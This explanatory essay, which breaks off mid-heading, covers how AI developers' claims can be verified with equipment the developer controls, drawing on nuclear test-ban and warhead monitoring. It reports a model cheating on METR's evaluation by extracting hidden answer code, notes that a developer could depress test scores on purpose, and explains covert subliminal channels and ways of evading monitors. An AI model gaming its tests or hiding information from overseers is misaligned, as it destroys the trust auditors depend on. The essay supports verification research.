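# Verifying AI developers' claims when the monitoring equipment belongs to the developer

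## The problem: trusting an instrument that the inspected party controls

Verification, in arms control and more recently in AI governance, means testing what a party says about its own conduct. Foreign inspectors count some of the missiles a state has declared, and an auditor or regulator looks for evidence that an AI developer trained and tested a model the way it said it did. In both fields, much of the evidence comes from instruments on the premises of the inspected party, which often bought them, runs them and repairs them. Arms inspectors have faced this difficulty since the Cold War. It is newer in AI, where the instruments are mostly the developer's own computers.

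Suppose an auditor receives a file from a developer. According to the file, the developer trained a new model with 3 × 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the finished model passed a test of whether it would help someone carry out a cyberattack. (Training is the long computation, on thousands of specialised chips, that sets a model's internal numbers, its weights. The count of operations measures the computing effort, or "compute", and gives a rough guide to how capable the model will be.) So far the file is only a declaration, the developer's own statement. For it to count as evidence, the auditor needs good answers to four questions:

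1. Is the device what the developer says it is? Some combination of chips and software produced the count, and a counter that skips every tenth operation still prints a neat total.
2. Are the data unaltered? Between the counter and the auditor's desk the number passed through storage and several pairs of hands.
3. Are the data complete? The count may be right for one data centre while the developer did a third of the training in another.
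4. Does the measured quantity bear on the claim? An honest operation count does not reveal what the model learned, and a model may pass a test of dangerous skills because the test was easy.

A good answer to one of these questions does not make up for a bad answer to another, and they call for different kinds of work. An engineer can take an instrument apart to see whether it reports correctly, but completeness is a property of the whole verification system, as Brotz points out in *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems*. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes one proposal for AI, compute accounting, which adds up records of what the chips did to show what they did not do. A developer with 1,000 chips has 30,000 chip-days in a 30-day month. If trustworthy records cover 29,000 of them and do not overstate the compute used by declared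 jobs, then any hidden job on those chips used at most 1,000 chip-days. This calculation does not cover undeclared chips.

Relevance is easy to overlook because it can fail even when every instrument works. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate was 11.3 hours if those attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considered neither figure robust. Both estimates came from the same runs, so no seal or signature could have narrowed the gap. The test set-up also affects the result. OpenAI reported in 2026 that GPT-5.5 did better on long cyberattack exercises when the software around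 the model condensed earlier steps to keep the useful context. A developer that wanted a low score could therefore leave that feature out and still report the score truthfully.

### Host, monitor and two meanings of "authentication"

Treaty engineers call the inspected party the host and the inspecting party the monitor. In a treaty between two states, each side usually plays both parts, as Brotz notes, so each has reason to want rules it could accept in either role. This does not apply to an auditor, which has no data centre for the developer to inspect in return. Technical papers on AI mostly call the host the "prover" and the monitor the "verifier". Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, uses those terms and assumes that the prover may gain from breaking the rule but will break it only if it can still appear compliant, so the concern is cheating that can be hidden.

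The monitor worries about receiving false data, so it needs equipment authentication, which checks that an instrument follows the agreed design and reports true data. The host is more concerned about espionage. It needs certification that the equipment is safe to run in its facility and leaks no secrets beyond what the agreement allows. Brotz combines these into one test, which is whether the equipment does what the parties agreed and has no additional function. An extra function could make a violation look like compliance or leak the host's secrets. Some systems ease the host's concern with an information barrier, a device that measures something secret and shows only an agreed answer, such as yes or no.

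The hard part of authenticating monitoring equipment is proving that it has no hidden function. In *Authentication Procedures*, Kouzes, Bratcher and colleagues (2001) reported that American weapons-laboratory experts thought authentication must establish that the design is correct, that the builders followed it, that the finished system works accordingly, and that it contains no hidden feature that lets through material inconsistent with the declaration. Bench tests with known samples provide good evidence for the first three but weak evidence for the last, since a hidden switch may respond only to a signal that no tester thinks to send. Kouzes and colleagues therefore advised designers to keep systems as simple as possible, with a minimal operating system or none, and to prefer an older processor to a newer one with many unneeded features. They expected cost to rise steeply with the level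 of confidence, which never reaches 100 per cent. An AI data centre has thousands of advanced chips and many layers of software, contrary to almost all of this advice.

The word "authentication" has a second meaning, which causes confusion. In American usage it refers to the equipment, as above. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear plants, uses it for data. In the 2022 edition of its *Safeguards Glossary*, authentication measures give assurance that information is genuine and comes from a particular instrument. The agency calls its checks on the instrument itself validation (whether it meets its design) and authorization (whether it serves the inspection purpose). *A Modular Approach to Trusted System Design for Arms Control Treaty Verification* (Polack, Brubaker and colleagues, 2020) takes its definition from an international disarmament partnership.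 That definition follows the American pattern and adds that nobody has altered, removed or replaced the equipment. Here, "equipment authentication" refers to the instrument, and "data authentication" refers to proof that a record came from a given device and has not changed since.

Data authentication depends on equipment authentication. According to the IAEA glossary, once someone has compromised a security-critical component, the agency can no longer authenticate the equipment's data.

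### Who had the equipment last

Brotz counts equipment as host-provided if the host was the last party to have sole control of it. This includes an off-the-shelf instrument from a neutral manufacturer if the host buys it and has it ready before the inspectors arrive. The manufacturer's honesty offers assurance only up to delivery, because the host has sole control of the instrument after that.

The rule is severe when applied to AI, because a developer that buys chips from Nvidia, installs them behind its own locks and loads its own software has host-provided equipment in every rack. A meter that the monitor brings but leaves unguarded in the host's building for a month also counts as the host's. Kouzes and colleagues therefore conclude that the monitor must re-authenticate any equipment that has not stayed in a protected state between visits.

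Host supply does, however, give the host the strongest protection for its secrets, and some hosts will accept nothing else. It moves the burden of proof onto the monitor, which then needs ways to detect tampering. One of the better ways is random selection, in which the host builds several identical units and the monitor randomly picks which to use and which to take home and dismantle. The host cannot know where a rigged unit will end up, and if it rigs them all, the monitor will have a rigged one to examine. For commercial software, Kouzes and colleagues suggest a blind buy, in which the seller does not know that the copy will be used in an inspection.

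### Hashes, commitments and signatures

Much of the AI work relies on three cryptographic tools, which help mainly with the question of whether data are unaltered.

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, turns "hello" into 64 characters that begin 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into 64 that begin 185f8db3. The same input always gives the same hash, and no one has published a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash. Treaty engineers can therefore check software by hashing the program on the instrument and comparing the result with the hash of a trusted "golden copy". A single changed bit makes the comparison fail.

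A commitment is a hash of some data that the developer hands over now and may later have to back up by producing the data. Suppose the developer hashes its training log on 1 March and gives the auditor only the 64-character hash. In June the auditor asks for the log, hashes it and compares the two hashes. If anyone has changed a line since March, they will differ. Until June the log stays secret, because nobody can work back from a hash to a long file. If the developer hashed something short, such as the number of operations, the auditor could hash likely figures until one matched, so the developer first adds a long random number. In Shavit's scheme the chips themselves hash snapshots of the model's weights, and the monitor can later demand the weights behind a hash. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes hashing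 everything that enters or leaves a data centre, so that an auditor can ask for any part of it afterwards.

A commitment can show that a record hasn't changed since the commitment was made, but a log that was already false when committed on 1 March will still match in June. The host may also refuse to produce the file or say that it is lost. Shavit would treat a refusal as a sign of guilt, as auditors of company accounts do.

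A digital signature ties a record to the holder of a secret key. In a toy example of the RSA scheme, a power meter holds the secret number 7, and the numbers 3 and 33 are public. To sign the reading 4, the meter computes 4^7 = 16,384 and keeps the remainder after division by 33, which is 16. Anyone can check the signature by computing 16^3 = 4,096, whose remainder after division by 33 is 4, the original reading. If someone changes the reading to 5, the signature no longer matches. Real RSA keys are hundreds of digits long, so nobody can feasibly work out the secret number from the public ones. Devices normally sign a hash of the record instead of the record itself.

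A valid signature shows the auditor that the key signed this exact record. If the host has copied the key out of the meter and used it to sign false readings, or has clamped the meter to the wrong cable, the signature is still valid but the reading is wrong. Remote attestation, in which a chip signs a report of what hardware and software it is running, applies the same method to the device itself, so it also depends on who can get at the key.

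### How many records to check

Monitors can rarely check everything, so they check a random sample. Repeating a whole training run to see whether it produces the declared model, for example, would take as much computation as the original run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) instead describes re-running randomly chosen parts of the declared work.

Let p be the share of records that are false, and k the number the monitor checks. One random record is genuine with probability 1 − p. All k are genuine with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of finding at least one false record is therefore

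1 − (1 − p)^k.

If 1 per cent of the records are bad (p = 1%), 300 random checks (k = 300) will find at least one with probability 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 per cent. 300 checks do about as well on a million records as on ten thousand. Ateniese and colleagues (2011), in *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, used the same reasoning for files on an untrusted storage server and found that 460 random checks detect 1 per cent corruption more than 99 per cent of the time. If no record is checked twice, the chance of detection is at least as high as the formula gives.

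The number of checks needed depends heavily on p, the fraction of records that are false. For a 95 per cent chance of finding a false record, the monitor needs roughly 3/p checks, or 3,000 if one record in a thousand is false. If a single record in a million is false, 300 checks have a 0.03 per cent chance of finding it. Ateniese and colleagues concede that plain spot checks are unsatisfactory in such cases. This is a serious limit for AI, since the one false record may hide a forbidden training run. Larger violations are easier to catch. On Shavit's assumptions about chip speed and record-keeping, inspectors need to sample about 60 chips a year for a 90 per cent chance of catching a run of about 1.3 × 10^26 operations among 100,000 chips. For a run the size of OpenAI's GPT-3, about 400 times smaller, they need to sample around 24,000.

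The IAEA first estimates how many items a state would have to falsify to divert a given amount of nuclear material. It then computes the sample size as N(1 − β^(1/D)), where N is the number of items, D the number falsified and β the acceptable chance of missing them all. It commonly aims for a detection probability of 20, 50 or 90 per cent. If a store holds 1,000 containers and a diverter must tamper with 10, inspectors would need to check 23, 67 or 206 containers respectively.

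All of these figures assume that checking a false record always reveals that it is false. The IAEA separates selection probability (the chance that the sample includes a bad item) from identification probability (the chance that the measurement shows the item is bad). If checks identify only half of the false records sampled, the 95 per cent in the example above falls to about 78 per cent. The host must also be unable to predict the selection, and should be bound by a commitment before it learns which records the monitor wants. Even then, sampling cannot reveal records that the host left out.

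### The AI records at issue

Three kinds of record matter for AI. Logs list which jobs ran, who had access to the model, and what it produced. Compute records give the number of chips, their hours of use, and the operations they performed. Evaluation results report what a model could do, or tended to do, in tests.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that users, policymakers, investors, insurers and others need reliable ways to check developers' safeguards. Compute records matter most to regulators with a threshold to enforce and to governments that want to know whether a rival is keeping an agreement. Any deal that came out of the US-China talks on AI would put both governments in that position. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* says that self-reporting by developers does not replace outside verification, but acknowledges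 that even data on location or computing capacity could reveal strategic secrets.

Current practice falls somewhat short of what such users would need. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5, it based part of its confidence that the results were not misleading on OpenAI's answers to a checklist, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). Four developers gave METR wider access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), but each could withdraw silently before approving the use of its non-public information.

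Brundage and colleagues rank audits in four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, which they describe as the peak of current practice, auditors take the company's statements largely at face value. At the second, auditors see samples of logs and compute records and assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. At the third, they have continuous monitoring and full access to the models, but still assume that the monitoring equipment works as intended. Auditors drop that assumption only at the fourth level, which Brundage and colleagues call "treaty-grade" and which was not yet feasible when they wrote in January 2026. The methods at that level include destroying sample chips to look for signs of tampering.

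## Test-ban monitoring stations run by the states they watch

Engineers first worked through the host-and-monitor problem in detail for a ban on nuclear tests. Seismometers, which record ground motion, detect small underground explosions best from nearby, so a monitor watching a country wants them inside its borders. Their messages then leave over lines that the host country can read, alter or cut.

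### A message the host can read but not forge

Gustavus Simmons worked on seismic sensors for test-ban monitoring at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. The monitoring country wanted to know that each reading had come from the sensor unaltered. The host country wanted to read every message, because a sealed box built by a rival might report on more than ground motion. Simmons used the term "authentication without secrecy" for a system that meets both demands.

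With a single shared key, the sensor would encrypt each reading and the monitor would decrypt it. The host could read the messages only if it also had the key, but it could then encrypt false readings that look genuine. Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, describes a partial solution in which the monitor gives the host each message's key as soon as the message has been sent. The host can then check a message only after letting it through, and a long message may already have carried a lot of information out of the country.

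Using separate keys for encryption and decryption removes the need for even that much trust. The sensor encrypts each message with a secret key, as in a digital signature, and the monitor gives the host the matching decryption key in advance. The host decrypts each message and checks that it contains only what was expected before forwarding it. The host cannot forge a message because it does not have the secret key.

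The decrypting key will, however, turn any number into something. In the toy power-meter example, where the public numbers were 3 and 33, a forger could start by picking 5 as the signature. 5^3 is 125, which leaves 26 after division by 33, so a reading of 26 with the signature 5 passes the check even though the meter never measured 26. The monitor needs some way to recognise such nonsense, and Simmons's solution is to put fixed content in every message. In his example a reading takes up 48 bits, and 16 zeroes follow it. There are 2^64 possible encrypted messages of 64 bits, or ciphers, and only 2^48 of them decrypt to something that ends in 16 zeroes. A cipher picked at random therefore passes with probability

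2^48 / 2^64 = 2^−16, or 1 in 65,536.

This is the chance that a single blind guess passes. A host with the decrypting key can also test guesses in private, and a modern computer would need only seconds to find one that passes. The resulting reading would be random, since producing a particular reading takes about 2^64 tries. Even so, a working system needs far more than 16 fixed bits.

### A hidden bit in the signature

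In 1983, Simmons described a flaw in the host's check. The host confirms that the cipher decrypts to the expected message, but it does not know whether other ciphers would have decrypted to the same message.

Suppose the monitor has secretly built the sensor with two encrypting keys instead of one. Each reading then has two possible ciphers, and the host's key decrypts both to the same correct reading. The sensor uses the first encrypting key to send a hidden 0 and the second to send a hidden 1. To recover the hidden bit, the monitor decrypts the cipher, encrypts the reading again with both keys and sees which result matches. The host can read the whole message and find nothing wrong with it, even though it carries an extra bit out of the country.

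Simmons called this the subliminal channel. It is a covert channel, a hidden way to send information through a link meant for something else. Under quite reasonable conditions, detecting it is as hard as breaking the cipher. In this version, the hidden bit weakens authentication because twice as many ciphers count as genuine, so a random forgery passes once in 2^15 tries instead of once in 2^16. At one hidden bit per message, a sensor that sends a message every minute could leak 1,440 bits a day, enough for 180 characters of text. Simmons later showed that some digital signature schemes can carry as many hidden bits as open ones.

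### Chained channels

Even with the hidden bit gone, separate keys don't ensure that a third country can trust the records. If the monitor built the sensor, it may have kept a copy of the secret key, which it could use to sign a false record of an explosion and accuse the host. A host that really had tested a weapon could claim that the monitor had forged the record, and the third country would have no way to tell which of them was lying.

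Simmons's answer, in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (1988), was to chain two or more authentication channels together so that each party needs to trust only the part it supplied. In a simple version, a unit built by the monitor signs each reading, then a unit built by the host signs it, and the reading counts as genuine only if both signatures are valid. Because each side lacks the other's key, the host cannot forge readings to hide an explosion and the monitor cannot forge readings that show one. If the host publishes its own key to cast doubt on the records, the monitor can still rely on its own signature. A successful forgery would need every party to take part. None of the data has to be kept secret, and third parties can check the result.

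After nearly two decades of work at Sandia, Simmons called this a complete technical solution. The claim depends on an assumption, stated at the start of the paper, that a working sensor system exists and that cheating happens only by forging, changing or resending messages. The scheme does not protect against a host that muffles the seismometer or pulls out the cable.

The simple version with two signing units also leaves the hidden bit in place, because the monitor's unit can still choose between two ciphers and the host's unit will sign either. Desmedt (1988), in *Subliminal-Free Authentication and Signature*, addresses this by giving the host a more active part. The monitor sends random questions that only the real sensor can answer. The host sits between them and mixes its own random numbers into the sensor's side of the exchange, which destroys any pattern the sensor planted but keeps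 the answers valid. The sensor can still send one signal by breaking off the exchange, but the host would see that. Each message requires several exchanges, and the proof loses its force once the monitor has checked it, so it is of little use for persuading a third country later. Desmedt also offered a version for lasting signatures but conceded that it was less practical. Neither version stops a sensor from hiding information in the timing of its transmissions, which needs a separate remedy.

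### How the test-ban network protects its data

The UN General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 10 September 1996. It bans all nuclear explosions, and its monitoring network is much larger than anything in Simmons's two-party examples. According to CTBTO's *The International Monitoring System*, a page by the treaty's organisation in Vienna, the complete network will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries:

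| Type | Stations | What they record |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic | 170 (50 primary, 120 auxiliary) | Shock waves in the ground |
| Radionuclide | 80 | Radioactive particles and gases in the air |
| Infrasound | 60 | Very low-frequency sound in the atmosphere |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | Sound in the ocean |

In February 2026 the CTBTO (2026) counted 307 of these 337 facilities as certified and operating.

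Work on a station starts with a survey of the site, for which the treaty gives coordinates. A contractor, usually chosen by international tender, then builds the station, and the CTBTO reviews the work. Before certifying the station, the CTBTO checks that the equipment and settings meet its specifications and that data reach Vienna on time. A local institution then runs the station under contract. Under Brotz's rule of last sole control, a station attended only by local staff counts as host-provided soon after the certifiers leave. In some countries the local institution is part of the armed forces. DW's *What is Russia hiding after radioactive blast?* (2019) reports that the CTBTO funds the stations in Russia and the Defence Ministry runs them.

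With so many states involved, the choice of cryptography was fairly easy. Every member may want to check the data, and with a shared key every member able to check a record could also forge one. A Sandia report of 1996, *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, recommended public-key methods for this reason among others and advised using them at all critical stations. Sandia National Laboratories' *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014) describes the protection of a station's data, which works roughly as follows:

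1. The equipment stands in a locked vault, cabinet or building with an intrusion switch. A seismic station reports the state of the switch within its ordinary data stream, and a radionuclide station sends a message when the state changes. Staff at the International Data Centre in Vienna watch for both.
2. A security token, a small device made for the purpose, generates the station's pair of keys. Nobody has to carry a secret key to the site. The public key goes to a certificate authority, which keeps track of which key belongs to which station.
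3. The station attaches a signature to each frame, a short block of data, and sends it to Vienna.
4. The International Data Centre checks the signature, and so can the national data centres that member states run. A revocation list shows the dates on which each key was valid.
5. If a signature fails, the International Data Centre does not use that frame to detect events.

Commands travelling in the other direction need the same protection, because anyone who could order a false calibration could make a station useless when it suited them. The CTBTO's technical staff authorise and sign the core commands, such as those to calibrate an instrument or measure its background. The station must authenticate every remote command before carrying it out.

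Sandia's slides describe one signature per frame, made at the station, with no equivalent of Simmons's chain of separately supplied units. Much therefore depends on the vault, because an operator who could reach the cable between the seismometer and the signing equipment without tripping the switch could feed in an invented signal and get a valid signature on it. Tamper-indicating seals, which a later section covers, address the same danger. In *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations*, Draelos identified a more basic problem in 1996, when the network was still a plan. The states had not yet agreed on whom the system should guard against (a threat model) or whom it may rely on (a trust model). Draelos also recommended sharing control of the keys among several parties and warned that the data centre in Vienna might be a single point of failure.

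### Comparing stations with one another

Sandia calls the network's approach "two-factor". For the second factor, which is geophysical, analysts look for sudden changes in a station's normal background and compare its signals with those from the rest of the network.

Seismometers in other countries make it much harder for a host to falsify its own station's data. Suppose a host tries to hide a test by replaying a quiet recording from last Tuesday. Large earthquakes occur somewhere in the world every few days, and seismometers on every continent record them, each at a time that depends on its distance from the earthquake. The replayed recording would lack any earthquake from today and might contain one from last Tuesday. To be convincing, the host would have to calculate what its station should have recorded and add it to the false signal in real time. Even then, instruments in neighbouring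 countries, which the host cannot access, might record the explosion.

The method needs several stations to record the same event. The network easily detected all six of North Korea's declared tests between 2006 and 2017. Small explosions are harder to check this way, because only the nearest station may detect them, leaving no other record to compare with its own. Radioactive particles present a similar difficulty, because the wind may carry them over very few of the 80 radionuclide stations.

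### A network without a treaty in force

The network operates provisionally because the treaty has never entered into force. By October 2026, 188 states had signed the treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). In July, Tonga became the 179th state to ratify it, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026). But the treaty can't enter into force until 44 named states have all ratified it, and nine of them, including the United States and China, have not.

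Until the remaining required states ratify, the CTBTO cannot use the treaty's strongest tool, on-site inspection at short notice. A host state can also justify switching a station off by arguing that the treaty is not in force, as Russia did in 2019. The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) reported in August that a lack of funding threatened the monitoring work.

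### August 2019: five Russian stations stop transmitting

On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a military test site near Nyonoksa, on Russia's White Sea coast, killed five employees of the state nuclear company, Rosatom. Radiation rose in the nearby city of Severodvinsk. Non-proliferation analysts at the Middlebury Institute concluded that Russia had been testing a nuclear-powered cruise missile. Russia hosts seven radionuclide stations, but by 13 August only two were still sending data to Vienna (Webb 2019, *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns*).

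| Station | Stopped sending | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Dubna | 10 August | Still silent on 21 August |
| Kirov | 10 August | Still silent on 21 August |
| Zalesovo | 13 August | Reports conflict |
| Bilibino | 13 August | Sending again by 20 August |
| Peleduy | By 13 August | Sending again by 20 August |
| Ussuriysk | Did not stop | |
| Kamchatka | Did not stop | |

The dates for the first four come from The Fiji Times. The public learned that Peleduy had stopped sending data only on 20 August, when Lassina Zerbo, then head of the CTBTO, announced that Peleduy and Bilibino were back and were "backfilling", or sending the data from the missing days. The Moscow Times' *Some Russian Radiation Sensors Back Online After Rocket Explosion, Monitor Says* (2019) noted that nobody had mentioned Peleduy before. Meduza's *Russian officials have openly acknowledged the country's August 8 nuclear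 blast* lists the station in the Altai region (Zalesovo) among those that returned, but Zerbo's announcement did not include it.

Zerbo also published a simulation of the plume, the cloud of particles from the explosion. In the simulation, the plume was likely to reach Dubna and Kirov just after those stations stopped sending data, and it then moved east across Siberia. The two stations that kept sending, Ussuriysk and Kamchatka, were well away from its path.

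Russian officials first told the CTBTO that the stations had "communication and network issues". On 20 August the deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said instead that sending data was strictly voluntary for any country and that the organisation's mandate did not cover the development of weapons.

Ryabkov's second point had some substance. The accident was not a nuclear test, and the stations could have revealed a good deal about it. They measure which radioactive isotopes are in the air and in what proportions. An expert can use those measurements to distinguish a reactor from a bomb or a nuclear battery, and may be able to infer something about the design. The readings would have gone to all 184 states that had signed the treaty by then, including the United States. Simmons and Desmedt worried about secrets hidden in a signature, but here the ordinary, agreed readings could have exposed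 a military secret. Russia's weather service later named four isotopes it had detected in Severodvinsk, which confirmed that nuclear fission had taken place but revealed little else.

### The odds of a coincidence

Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress, a scientist at the Middlebury Institute, calculated the probability that the stations had failed by chance. According to Pollack's (2019) summary in *Guest Post*, it was "extraordinarily unlikely" that five stations would independently stop transmitting within days of each other, and even less likely that they would do so within days of a nearby radiological accident.

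A rough calculation with invented failure rates shows why. Suppose each station breaks down about twice a year, which gives it a 4 per cent chance of failing in any given week, and that the breakdowns are independent. The probability that at least five of the seven fail in the same week is then about 2 in a million. Doubling the failure rate raises it to only about 60 in a million.

The figure of 2 in a million assumes that the five stations failed independently. But the official explanation was network problems, and a fault in a shared network could silence several stations at once. If such a fault happened once in ten years, its chance in any given week would be about 1 in 500, roughly a thousand times greater than 2 in a million. The low odds therefore rule out five separate breakdowns but are little evidence against a shared one.

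The order and location of the failures are better evidence against an innocent shared fault. Such a fault would have had to stop two western stations on 10 August, stop three more by the 13th, and spare the two that the plume was going to miss. There are 21 ways to choose five stations out of seven, so if five had failed at random, the chance that they would be exactly the five near the plume's path was about 1 in 21. That is suggestive but hardly conclusive, especially as analysts noticed the pattern afterwards. Ryabkov's statement arguably counts for more, because a government with a broken network has no obvious need to add that it was never obliged to send the data.

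### What signatures cannot do about silence

A signature protects messages that arrive but cannot show why one is missing, so a host that does not want to risk a forgery can send nothing. Russia did not have to defeat the token, the intrusion switch or the cipher to do this.

Radionuclide stations report daily, so the CTBTO in Vienna notices a gap at once. Interpreting the gap is harder, because stations also break down for ordinary reasons. The CTBTO tracks these failures. A conference poster, *A Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA) of the IMS radionuclide station* (2015), describes how CTBTO staff used daily health reports and incident records to classify the failures of 2013 and 2014. With such a history, analysts can check whether an outage is unusual for that station in that season. Shavit would treat an AI developer's refusal to produce a file as an admission of guilt. Treating every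 station outage that way would not work, because at the invented failure rate above, 80 stations would produce about three new outages a week.

The rule that excludes data with bad signatures keeps forged data out of the analysis, but it also lets a host remove genuine data by spoiling the signatures. For detecting events, this has the same effect as unplugging a cable, although there would be a record of the failed checks in Vienna.

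Backfilled data are a partial remedy. Draelos had recommended that stations store recent data, and Anne Pellegrino of the Middlebury Institute told DW that the silent stations had probably gone on recording. If a station signed its frames when it recorded them and sent them ten days later, the gap does little lasting harm. But the monitor cannot easily tell when the frames were signed, because their dates come from the station's own equipment, and only the host has access to that equipment during an outage. It would help if the station committed to its data by sending out a hash of each day's measurements on the same day. However, a host that has cut the connection would also block the hash, even though it is only 64 characters long.

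The host cannot stop other countries' equipment from reporting. Jeffrey Lewis, also at Middlebury, argued in August 2019 that the network was too dense for this kind of concealment to hide an event. That was somewhat optimistic for this plume, which stayed almost entirely over Russia in Zerbo's simulation. Meduza judged that the best-placed stations outside the country were in Mongolia and northern China, and the CTBTO published no findings from them. But Rofer (2020) wrote a year later that stations some distance from the accident had given the world early warning. She also recalled a 2017 release of radioactive ruthenium, which scientists took two years to trace to the Mayak nuclear facility in Russia, using wind patterns and the material they had collected.

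The outages themselves made news around the world and indicated the plume's path about as clearly as the readings might have. Lewis remarked that making guilty parties act guilty is an underrated part of verification. Russia still kept other countries from getting that period's isotope data at the time, which may have been all it wanted.

### An accusation against China

The network's data were central to a larger dispute in 2026. On 6 February an American under secretary of state, Thomas DiNanno, accused China of carrying out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and hiding it by decoupling, which means setting off the explosion in a large underground cavity so that the ground shakes less. China called the accusation groundless. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) describes DiNanno's statement as the first direct US accusation that China had violated its obligations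 under the treaty.

The signal was tiny, with a magnitude of about 2.75. Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reported that PS23, a treaty network station in Kazakhstan, recorded the signal. The station is about 450 miles from Lop Nur, China's main test site. Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, saw "very little possibility" that the signal was anything but a single explosion, according to WBHM's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*.

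On the day of the accusation, the CTBTO said that its network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test at the time of the alleged test. Eleven days later it added that there had been two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart. The coordinates it gave put them about 60 kilometres from each other. The network can identify explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. These events were far below that level, so the CTBTO could not determine their cause with confidence from its data alone.

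NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that specialises in seismology, found the signal independently. The signal's compressional waves, which push and pull the ground along their direction of travel, were strong compared with its shear waves, which move the ground sideways. Explosions often produce this pattern, but earthquakes can too, particularly in recordings from only one good station. NORSAR said it could neither confirm nor refute the accusation. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found that satellite images were also inconclusive.

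Decoupling makes the measurement harder to interpret. According to a 2012 report by the US National Academies of Sciences, cited by Liang, the greatest reduction on record was a factor of 70, in a salt dome, and the expected reduction in rock is a factor of 20 to 40. China's tests at Lop Nur took place in granite and other rock, where a decoupled explosion of 300 tons would look like one of roughly 8 to 15 tons. Seismologists can sometimes detect explosions that small at a known test site by comparing new signals with recordings of earlier tests there. They may still be unable to tell whether a faint signal came from a small explosion, a larger one in a cavity, or an earthquake.

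China had no control over PS23, so tampering by the host was not at issue. The two sides argued over what the signal meant. Signatures could not help resolve that, and comparison with other stations could help only a little, because the event was too small for most of them to record. The dispute was about the last of the four questions an auditor has to answer, whether the measured quantity bears on the claim.

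Inspectors at the site could look for other kinds of evidence, but the treaty allows inspections only after it enters into force. The CTBTO is still preparing for them. In November 2026 about 250 experts from more than 60 countries took part in a practice inspection in Namibia, according to Kommersant's *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»* (2026). Meanwhile, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reported that in autumn 2026 the United States set off conventional explosives in a tunnel to imitate a decoupled nuclear test, to help its instruments detect such tests. The United States has also raised its doubts with China in confidential talks, according to Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal.

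The Arms Control Association wants the nuclear powers to agree on voluntary measures at their former test sites to show that current work there complies with the treaty. It and other groups first proposed this in 2005, when some governments dismissed the idea as premature.

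## Measuring warheads with equipment the host supplies

Readings from the test-ban network go to every member state, and they endanger a host's secrets only in unusual cases such as the accident of 2019. Nuclear warheads are harder to measure because any accurate reading contains design secrets. Arms treaties have mostly avoided this difficulty by counting missiles and bombers instead. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) points out that no state has yet tried to confirm another's dismantlement of nuclear weapons under an arms control agreement. To do this, inspectors would need to check that a container holds a real warhead before the host dismantles the contents. Otherwise the host could dismantle a dummy and keep the weapon.

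### What a warhead's radiation gives away

Each radioactive isotope gives off gamma rays at its own set of energies. A detector counts the rays at each energy, and the resulting chart, called a spectrum, shows which isotopes are present and in what proportions. The spectrum also depends on the mass and arrangement of the material, since the outer layers absorb some of the rays from inside. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) reports that all nuclear-armed states treat the amounts and layout of material in a warhead as highly sensitive, and that an inspector could work them out from the spectrum. If the inspector comes from a country without nuclear weapons, unrestricted access to a warhead would also breach both countries' obligations under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NORSAR, 2012).

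Hosts therefore insist on an information barrier. A computer inside a shielded enclosure analyses the spectrum, and the inspector sees only a green or a red light. The parties agree beforehand on what the green light means. In an attribute system, it means the item has certain properties, such as containing more than a set mass of plutonium. In a template system, it means the item's spectrum matches that of a warhead the inspectors already accept as genuine, perhaps because they picked it at random from a deployed missile. The template is secret too, so someone has to store it safely between inspections.

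Around 2000 the United States was paying for a facility at Mayak, in Russia, to store up to 50 tons of plutonium from dismantled weapons. *Design Guidelines for Authenticable Systems* (Geelhood, Hansen and colleagues, 2001) describes the monitoring equipment planned for the facility, all of which Russia was to build. One device would check each arriving canister for weapons-grade plutonium. Another would measure a sample of the stored canisters for mass and other attributes. American inspectors would see little more than pass or fail lights.

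Seismologists can compare a suspicious record with those from other stations, but an inspector who sees only a light has very little to check it against. When the warhead is genuine, a device that always shows green gives the same result as a trustworthy one. Geelhood and colleagues concluded that an inspector who cannot establish that the device is trustworthy would do better to accept the host's word about the canisters and save the cost of the device.

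### Checking the device

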